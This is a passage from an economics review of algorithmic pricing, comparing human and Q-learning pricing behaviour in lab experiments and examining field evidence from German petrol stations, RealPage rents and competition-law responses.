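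Werner estimates that 29% of the people who faced one program in a two-firm market undercut it every other round. They earned 180 by charging 3 while it charged 4, then 30 when both charged 1. They averaged 105 a round, less than the 120 they would have earned by always charging 4. With two programs and one person, the same tactic is more profitable than cooperating. It earns 180 and 20 in alternate rounds, an average of 100, while a third of the monopoly profit is 80. Three firms that all followed the programs' policy would therefore not be in a Nash equilibrium, and some participants found the profitable deviation within 53 rounds. But about 29% of people used the tactic in this market too, so its popularity did not depend much on whether it was profitable.

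In Werner's three-firm markets, replacing one person with a program lowered prices, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. Normann and Sternberg (2021), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction*, found the opposite. Their 309 paid participants chose between a high and a low price, and in some markets a hand-written algorithm ran one of the three firms. The algorithm started with the high price, then charged it with a probability equal to the share of its rivals that had done so in the previous round. When participants did not know whether an algorithm was present, firms chose the high price 51% of the time in the final game with the algorithm and 22% without it. When participants did know, the figures were 38% and 28%, and the difference was not significant.

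The two rules differ in how easily they return to a high price. If one of its two rivals charges the high price, Normann and Sternberg's rule also charges it half the time. Werner's program usually returns to the high price only after all three firms have charged 1, so two people who want to restore high prices must first cut their prices together, and most failed to coordinate. The number of available prices also differed, so the rules may not explain the whole gap. Even where the algorithm raised prices, the firm that used it earned less than its rivals, which would discourage any firm from adopting it first.

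People collude less as the number of firms in a market rises. Huck, Normann and Oechssler documented this in 2004, and Normann and Sternberg report that in laboratory experiments since then, two firms can collude, four or more usually cannot, and results for three are mixed. Adding firms also lowers the prices that programs set, but the size of the drop varies widely. In Werner's market, a third firm lowered the price by 1.72 for programs and by 0.44 for people in their last game. In the four-firm simulations of Calvano and colleagues and of Lee, where the products differ, some programs still earned more than half of the extra profit that monopoly pricing would bring. If people could not collude in those four-firm markets, replacing them with programs would do more harm there than in two-firm markets, but neither study included people.

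### When people can refuse the algorithm

Real firms choose whether to use pricing software. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) studied this choice with 300 participants in Werner's two-firm market, using the same frozen policy. All participants first practised against the algorithm. One group then set all prices themselves. Members of a second group could hand over their pricing to the algorithm for a whole game, and members of a third could receive its recommendations and override them.

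In the first of five games, prices were highest in the group that could delegate pricing to an algorithm. By the fifth, the average price was about 3.1 in the group without an algorithm, 2.7 in the delegation group and 2.2 in the group that received recommendations. When both firms delegated, they always charged 4. But often only one did, and in about a third of those markets the other player undercut it every other round. In the recommendation group, people often charged more than 1 when the algorithm recommended 1. Because the algorithm recommended 4 again only after both firms had charged 1, these attempts to raise prices prolonged the price war.

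Normann and colleagues think players undercut because they wanted to beat their opponent. A program rewarded only for its own profit has no such motive. However, their paper also cites an experiment in which people deviated too often against a computer whose strategy they knew, with no other person to beat. So some of the undercutting may have been a mistake.

*Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people designed the pricing policy themselves. Participants chose a starting price and rules for what to do after winning or losing a sale, and their rules then competed for 50 periods. Language models were given the same task. Models that reason before answering often chose tit-for-tat, which copies the rival's last move, and reached higher prices than people did. Models without reasoning undercut more often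 and reached low prices. Any common price from 2 to 10, the full range, can be a Nash equilibrium of this game, so people and models could settle on very different prices without either making a mistake.

### How readily people and programs cooperate

*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares people with Q-learning programs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both defect, each gets 25. If only one defects, the defector gets 50 and the other player gets 12. The researchers varied the reward for mutual cooperation from 32 to 48 and the chance of another round from 50% to 95%. They combined earlier data with new sessions involving 240 paid participants.

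Both people and programs generally cooperated more when the reward or the chance of another round was higher. But people cooperated more than programs in all twelve versions of the game, and significantly more in eight. With a reward of 40 and a 75% chance of another round, people cooperated about 60% of the time and programs less than 1%.

This seems to conflict with Werner's finding that two programs collude better than two people. The incentives were similar. In Werner's market, a firm earns 150 more than at the competitive price if it undercuts the monopoly price, and 90 more, or 60% of that gain, if it shares the monopoly profit. A reward of 40 in the prisoner's dilemma gives the same ratio.

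However, the two studies used very different amounts of exploration. Kasberger and colleagues' main programs tried each entry in their tables at random about 20 times, while Werner's settings imply roughly 100,000. When Kasberger and colleagues raised the number to 1,000, programs cooperated slightly more than people in the two versions where cooperation was most attractive, but still less in the other ten. Whether programs or people collude more therefore depends partly on how much exploration the researcher chooses.

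People and programs also used different strategies to cooperate. People often used tit-for-tat or grim trigger, which defects forever once anyone has defected. Programs often used win-stay lose-shift and hardly ever used grim trigger. But when the researchers rotated the programs among many partners during training, as laboratories do with people, grim trigger became common. Part of the difference therefore came from the training method.

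In online experiments, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) found that people's cooperation depended on whether they faced an algorithm trained to imitate humans or one trained to maximise profit. A theoretical threshold for cooperation predicted people's behaviour better against the profit-maximiser than against the imitator.

### Reinforcement rules that resemble human learning

Psychologists used reinforcement to describe human learning long before economists trained neural networks with it. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) traces the idea to Bush and Mosteller, whose 1955 rule made an action more likely after a good result. Ido Erev and Alvin Roth applied a similar rule to games. Players keep a score for each action and choose actions with probabilities proportional to the scores. After each round, they add their payoff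 to the score of the action they took. If the scores for heads and tails both start at 10 and a player earns 5 by choosing heads, the probability of choosing heads again rises from 50% to 60%.

In *Predicting How People Play Games* (1998), Erev and Roth tested reinforcement learning rules on experiments with at least 100 rounds, in games whose only equilibrium requires players to randomise. Even a rule with one adjustable parameter described people's choices better than the equilibrium did. Letting the simulated players forget old payoffs and occasionally experiment improved the predictions. They also predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the other experiments, which is a harder test than fitting the rule to the data it explains.

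This success does not carry over to deep reinforcement learning. Erev and Roth's basic rule keeps one score per action, so it ignores the future and cannot learn to respond to a rival's last price, but its behaviour can change noticeably within a few rounds. A Q-learner can plan ahead and respond to past prices, but it learns far more slowly. Kasberger and colleagues stopped training theirs once the policies had stayed the same for 100 million rounds, or after a billion rounds in total. In a session of 15 games, each with a 95% chance of another round, people play an average of only 300 rounds.

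Deep reinforcement learning also typically needs a lot of experience. Rawat notes that programs with no prior knowledge of a task can need millions of trials to find policies that animals learn quickly. Rawat adds that in many economic applications, the algorithm is just a numerical method for solving equations. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) still lists testing reinforcement learning against real human decisions as future research.

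### Forecasts that settle and forecasts that don't

People's expectations can converge to rational expectations in one market and fail to in another. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) showed this in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback*. They paid students according to how accurately they forecast a price over 50 rounds. Six students formed each market, and their average forecast helped to determine the price. Apart from small random shocks, the price was either

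60 − (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

or

60 + (20/21) × (average forecast − 60)

The rational forecast is 60 in both versions. The first resembles the wheat market, where a high expected price lowers the actual one, and forecasts soon settled near 60. The second resembles a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy and so raise it. Students in this version tended to follow trends, and prices often swung slowly above and below 60.

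The students had much less reason to correct their forecasts in the second version. If everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 50.5 in the first version and 69.5 in the second. The forecasts are therefore off by 19.5 in the first and only 0.5 in the second, although they are equally far from the rational forecast in both.

A proof that learning converges may therefore be little help in predicting what happens in a realistic amount of time. Without shocks, agents who first expected a price of 70 and then always expected the average of past prices would eventually reach 60 in either version. In the second version, they would still expect about 68 after 50 rounds and would need more than a million rounds to get down to 65.

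### Small stakes and short sessions

Simulations predict the direction of people's responses better than the size. People and programs both charge less when they have more rivals and generally cooperate more when the rewards for cooperating are higher, but the size of these responses differs widely between them. Some of that difference may come from how laboratories run experiments.

In Normann and colleagues' experiment, a participant who undercut the algorithm every other round earned 15 points a round less than one who always charged 4. A euro was worth 140 points, and only one of the five games counted towards pay, so the expected loss was about 2 cents a round. Many people might accept that loss to beat an opponent. A firm that did the same would give up an eighth of its profit, so managers might behave more like profit-maximising programs than students do. Repeating the experiment with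 higher pay would help to test this.

Short sessions also compare beginners with fully trained programs. People's prices in Werner's three-firm market were still rising when the third game ended. Werner reached the same conclusions in additional sessions with six games instead of three, so session length probably does not explain the results. Giving both sides the same number of rounds would not make the test fairer, because a Q-learner with Werner's settings still chooses almost at random after 53 rounds, while people arrive with years of experience with prices and bargaining.

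The program in Werner's mixed markets had also stopped learning, so people could study a rival whose strategy never changed. A program that kept learning might have learned to stop people from undercutting it every other round, or started undercutting them first.

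## What pricing algorithms in use have done to prices

Petrol stations, online shops and landlords already use software to set or recommend their prices, so economists can look for its effects in real markets. They rarely see the software, so they often have to infer from the prices which firms use it, and they can seldom tell whether it learns.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that adopting the software raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices), but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

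German stations must report every price change to a public database, but no record shows which of them bought pricing software. The researchers inferred this from four signs: how often a station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to changes in the oil price and the local weather. For each sign, they used a statistical test to find the week in which the station's behaviour changed most. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other (Clark and Ershov, 2023). About 20% of stations met this criterion, most of them in the summer of 2017.

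Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station may buy software when its local market is already changing. The researchers therefore used the share of the brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, a variable that affects whether a station adopts but should not affect its margin in any other way. A brand that helps its stations pay for software makes adoption more likely at all of them, whatever is happening in one neighbourhood. Using this instrument, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15% on average.

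The increase was larger where every local station adopted a pricing algorithm, but the reported figures differ. Clark and Ershov put it at almost 40%, while a Marketing Science Institute (2024) announcement of a later talk by Ershov gave 30%. Assad reported 28% for markets with two stations in an early draft.

In another draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimate that margins in two-station markets rose by 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre, which is 1.60 euros on a 50-litre tank. Average margins did not change when only one of the two stations adopted a pricing program, and they began to rise only about a year after both had. Stations also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The researchers conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting was unprofitable.

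This study is the best field evidence for learned collusion, but it has gaps. Stations were identified as adopters partly by how fast they responded to competitors, so adopters were likely to show faster responses. Their faster response to price cuts but not to price rises is more informative. The instrument also fails if a brand changes its pricing strategy when it introduces the software. If head office told all its stations to stop undercutting, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of that instruction. The year's delay could mean either that the programs were learning or that managers were adjusting the settings.

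The researchers also did not know what the software did. Harrington (2024) names a2i Systems as a supplier that many German stations used. According to Clark and Ershov, suppliers in this industry advertise machine learning and say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention, but the suppliers publish few details.

### Quick reactions without learning

Friberg (2025), in *Pricing Algorithms*, knew which Swedish petrol stations used which algorithm and when, information that the German study lacked. Only a handful used AI between 2021 and 2023. They changed their prices much more often after adopting it, but their margins were somewhat lower on average. This need not contradict the German result. With so few AI stations in Sweden, most of them probably competed with stations that did not use AI, and German margins also did not rise in markets where only some stations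 used it.

Friberg's findings about simpler software are a bigger problem for the German study. Three of Sweden's four major chains used rule-based algorithms from outside suppliers. Where a station had only one nearby competitor, algorithms responded to price cuts faster than people did. A quick response to a price cut is therefore weak evidence of learning, and some of the German adopters may also have been using fixed rules.

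Fixed rules can raise prices too. Suppose again that a firm sells 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units at no cost, so that two firms charge 4 each in the Nash equilibrium. The second firm installs a program that observes the first firm's price and immediately sets the most profitable response, 3 + p₁/4. The first firm can change its price only once a week. It knows the program will respond to a price cut by cutting too, so it has less to gain from a low price. Its best choice is 4.29, and the program responds with 4.07. Both prices are above 4, and the firm with the program earns more (33.2 against 32.1).

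Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, found that some online retailers change their prices more often than others and respond automatically to their rivals. They use a model to show that simple algorithms that do this can raise prices without collusion. A program that just copies its rival's price can raise them even more. For example, suppose a firm has no costs and would sell 12 − p₁ units at price p₁ if its rival always matched that price. The firm would then charge 6, the monopoly price.

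Many sellers on Amazon use repricers, programs that set prices by applying a rule to rivals' prices. Lee cites a 2022 study by Musolff that documents repricing patterns there consistent with tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without an agreement. However, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, point out that repricers typically cannot learn. Suppose two sellers each have costs of 10 dollars, and their programs undercut each other by 10 cents at a time until the price reaches 15 dollars, then return to 20. The price stays at least 5 dollars above cost, but the programs are only following a rule, which people may have chosen because they had learned it was profitable.

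### Landlords and batteries that share software

Many American landlords get recommended rents from software sold by one company, RealPage. Calder-Wang and Kim collected data on which management companies used such software and combined it with rents and occupancy in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019, about a quarter of the apartment buildings in their data used it.

The software could help each landlord respond faster to the market, or it could recommend rents that maximise the landlords' joint profit. During the recession, from 2008 to 2010, landlords with the software charged less than similar landlords without it and filled more of their apartments. This supports the first explanation, because coordination would not have led them to undercut their competitors. During the recovery, landlords with the software charged more and filled fewer apartments, which fits both explanations.

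To separate the two, Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants in ten cities choose between apartments. They then calculated how far above cost landlords would set rents, first if each maximised its own profit and then if all users of the same software maximised their joint profit. Subtracting these markups from actual rents gives two estimates of landlords' costs. In the correct model, unexplained changes in cost should be unrelated to factors that affect only demand. The joint-profit model did better on this test for users of each of the two main programs. Calder-Wang and Kim found no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs.

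The size of the effect is much less certain. Calder-Wang and Kim's paper estimates that coordination added 25 dollars a month to each apartment's rent, but their slides for a conference six days later give 53 dollars. The White House (2024) had estimated 70 dollars in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing*, assuming that landlords who used the software were coordinating.

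Even if landlords who use the same pricing supplier were coordinating, this would not show that independent programs learn to collude. A supplier that advises many landlords can raise their joint profit without any trial and error between rivals. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the algorithm and cannot explain how any coordination arises.

Landlords who pool their data may also charge different rents because they know more. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to separate this effect from collusion in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*. Another possible explanation is that landlords ignore their competitors when they estimate demand, which led to high rents in the Boston simulations of Baek and colleagues. But landlords could do this without sharing a software supplier, so it does not easily explain why the signs of coordination appeared only among users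 of the same program.

Shared software may also matter in electricity markets. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) identifies which companies' programs bid on behalf of large batteries in Australia. Bids moved together more closely in regions where a few of these companies' programs controlled most of the battery capacity. This could be because the batteries relied on the same forecasts, so it does not by itself show that the software raised electricity prices.

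### A million periods at one price an hour

German petrol margins rose within a year or two, while Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners needed about a million periods to settle. Frick notes that German stations changed their prices about once an hour on average. The table converts the length of several simulations into real time at that rate, and shows how often a station would have to change its price to fit as many periods into two years.

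| Method | Periods | Time at one price an hour | Interval needed for two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 1,000,000 | 114 years | 63 seconds |
| Soft actor-critic | 50,000 | 5.7 years | 21 minutes |
| Proximal policy optimisation | 5,000 | 7 months | 3.5 hours |
| Language models | 200 | 8 days | 3.7 days |

A period has to be long enough for the program to measure how its price affects sales. A petrol station that changed its price every 63 seconds would often have no customers between changes.

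The Q-learners' discount factor does not fit hourly pricing either. If each period is an hour, a factor of 0.95 makes a profit one week away worth about 0.02% as much as the same profit now, and no real firm is that impatient. Frick's programs avoid this problem by maximising average profit.

One reply is that firms can train their programs before using them. Clark and Ershov explain that commercial programs start with historical data, but this data cannot show how a rival's new program will respond. A firm could simulate the rival, but when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired Q-learners that had trained separately, prices fell most of the way to the Nash level. Training in advance is therefore more likely to produce high prices if rivals buy the same trained program. In that case, margins should rise soon after both stations start using it, but in Germany they took about a year to rise.

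Suppliers can also pool data. A supplier with 1,000 customers collects a million hourly observations in six weeks. This data helps it learn how drivers respond to prices, but is less useful for learning how a particular rival responds, because that rival may behave differently from the rest. If the supplier also works for the rival, the two stations are no longer independent learners, and the supplier could coordinate their prices directly.

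Firms may also use faster methods than Q-learning, so the 114 years do not rule out algorithmic collusion. But the faster methods keep prices high in different ways. Proximal policy optimisation charged high prices whatever its rival did, and Lee's language models mostly did not retaliate when undercut. Such models did not exist in 2017, so they cannot explain what happened at German petrol stations that year either. Frick adds that people took a similar time, a couple of years, to coordinate prices in another petrol market.

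### An audit that uses only the firm's record

A regulator can test a firm's prices without knowing its algorithm. Hartline reviews research, including some he co-authored, in which the regulator measures the firm's hindsight regret by comparing its actual profit with what the best fixed price would have earned against the same rival prices.

Suppose the two firms with no costs both charge the monopoly price of 6 and earn 36 each per period. Either firm could have earned 40.5 by charging 4.5 while the other still charged 6. Each firm therefore has a regret of 4.5, or 12.5% of its profit, and fails the test. If both charged 4, neither would have any regret. The firms fail at a price of 6 whether they punish undercutting, copy each other or misjudge demand, so the regulator doesn't need to know why the price is high.

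For this test, the regulator needs the prices of the firm and its rivals, an estimate of how sales respond to those prices, and the firm's costs. A firm that exaggerates its costs could pass, because 6 would be the Nash price if each unit cost 3 to make. Hartline describes a method, introduced by Nekipelov and colleagues in 2015, for finding all the combinations of preferences and regret that fit a record of behaviour. A regulator could use the same idea to calculate how high the firm's costs would have to be for the firm to pass, and compare that figure with its accounts.

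A firm that passes the test could not have earned much more against the prices its rivals actually charged, but the market may still not be competitive. In the example where one firm had a faster program, both firms charged more than 4, but the program had no regret and the slower firm's regret was less than half a percent of its profit. The slower firm kept its price high because it expected its rival to respond, and the test does not detect this effect because it holds the rival's prices fixed.

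A stricter audit would use swap regret, which tests each of the firm's prices separately. Hartline explains that a rival can exploit an algorithm with no hindsight regret to earn more than it could by committing to a strategy and letting the algorithm respond as well as possible. An algorithm with no swap regret prevents this. But the slower firm in the example only committed to a price, so low swap regret would not rule out that kind of price rise.

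The regulator must also decide how much regret to allow, since an honest firm needs time to learn. Under the formula Hartline gives for algorithms that observe only their own profits, a program choosing among ten prices needs about 1.6 million periods, or about 180 years at one price an hour, to guarantee regret below 1% of the largest possible profit. Most programs should do better than this worst-case guarantee. But if the regulator allowed regret of about 13%, which the formula permits after 10,000 periods, even the two firms that charge the monopoly price would pass.

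Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators could instead test programs in simulated markets before firms use them, and flag those that retaliate against price cuts. This requires access to the program, though not to its code. The test could flag the wrong programs, because most of the Q-learners that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso audited cut their prices even after a rival raised its own.

### How competition authorities treat pricing software

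Clark and Ershov explain that competition law targets agreements, so in most countries a firm does not break it by adopting pricing software on its own. In 2018, Germany's Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, wanted more evidence before recommending changes. It suggested that firms might eventually have to prove that their algorithms had not contributed to an infringement.

PYMNTS reports in *Between Efficiency and Illegality* that all the American cases on algorithmic pricing have involved allegations of illegal price-fixing. In the first criminal case, in 2015, David Topkins pleaded guilty to using algorithms to coordinate the prices of posters sold online. The software in that case carried out an agreement between people and did not learn to collude on its own.

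The US Department of Justice sued RealPage in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. Calder-Wang and Kim report that the settlement would require the company to stop using competitors' private data when its software is running and to remove features that limit price decreases. These terms concern shared data and product design, which simulations of independent learners leave out.

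Private plaintiffs have also sued RealPage. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) explains that the court chose to assess the alleged scheme by its effects on competition, rather than treat it as ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal whatever its effects. The court did so partly because landlords still made some pricing decisions themselves and the scheme had no enforcement mechanism. Whether undercutting is punished can therefore matter in court as well as in economic theory.

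The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published on 3 September, cover dominant firms that exclude competitors. The law firm White & Case reports that the Commission acknowledges it has rarely acted against groups of firms that became dominant together through tacit coordination, but adds that it may still need to in some situations, for instance where firms use algorithms. This leaves room for a case without an explicit agreement, but because the guidelines concern exclusion, they offer little help against firms that only charge high prices. The Finnish Competition and Consumer Authority (2026) notes that the guidelines bind only the Commission, though national courts and authorities may also use them.

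### Similar prices, different causes

Both the German study and the simulations show that prices can rise when competing firms all use software. Likewise, in Werner's two-firm laboratory markets, prices were clearly higher only when programs replaced both people. The German stations and the simulated Q-learners also responded to price cuts, and their prices took time to rise.

Fixed rules could explain much of this without any learning. Harrington notes that petrol prices can cycle, rising sharply and then falling gradually. Suppose two stations undercut each other by a cent at a time after each rise. If both switch to a rule that matches price cuts but never undercuts, prices stay near their peak. If only one switches, the other keeps undercutting and prices still fall. Margins would then rise mainly when both stations adopt the rule, and the stations would follow cuts but not rises, as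 in Germany.

People can also raise margins by a similar amount. UNSW BusinessThink describes David Byrne's research on Melbourne, where large petrol retailers coordinated their prices through a private information-sharing platform. Margins rose by about 30% over the seven years of the study.

The year-long delay before German margins rose is better evidence of learning than the high prices are, because a fixed rule does not easily explain it. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software, which would show whether margins rose only where rivals had the same supplier. If they rose just as much where rivals had different suppliers, a shared program could not be the main cause. Researchers could then randomly raise and lower some stations' prices to see how rivals respond. They would need to maintain some of the cuts for weeks, because in the simulations a single brief cut often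 lost money even when a better deviation was profitable.
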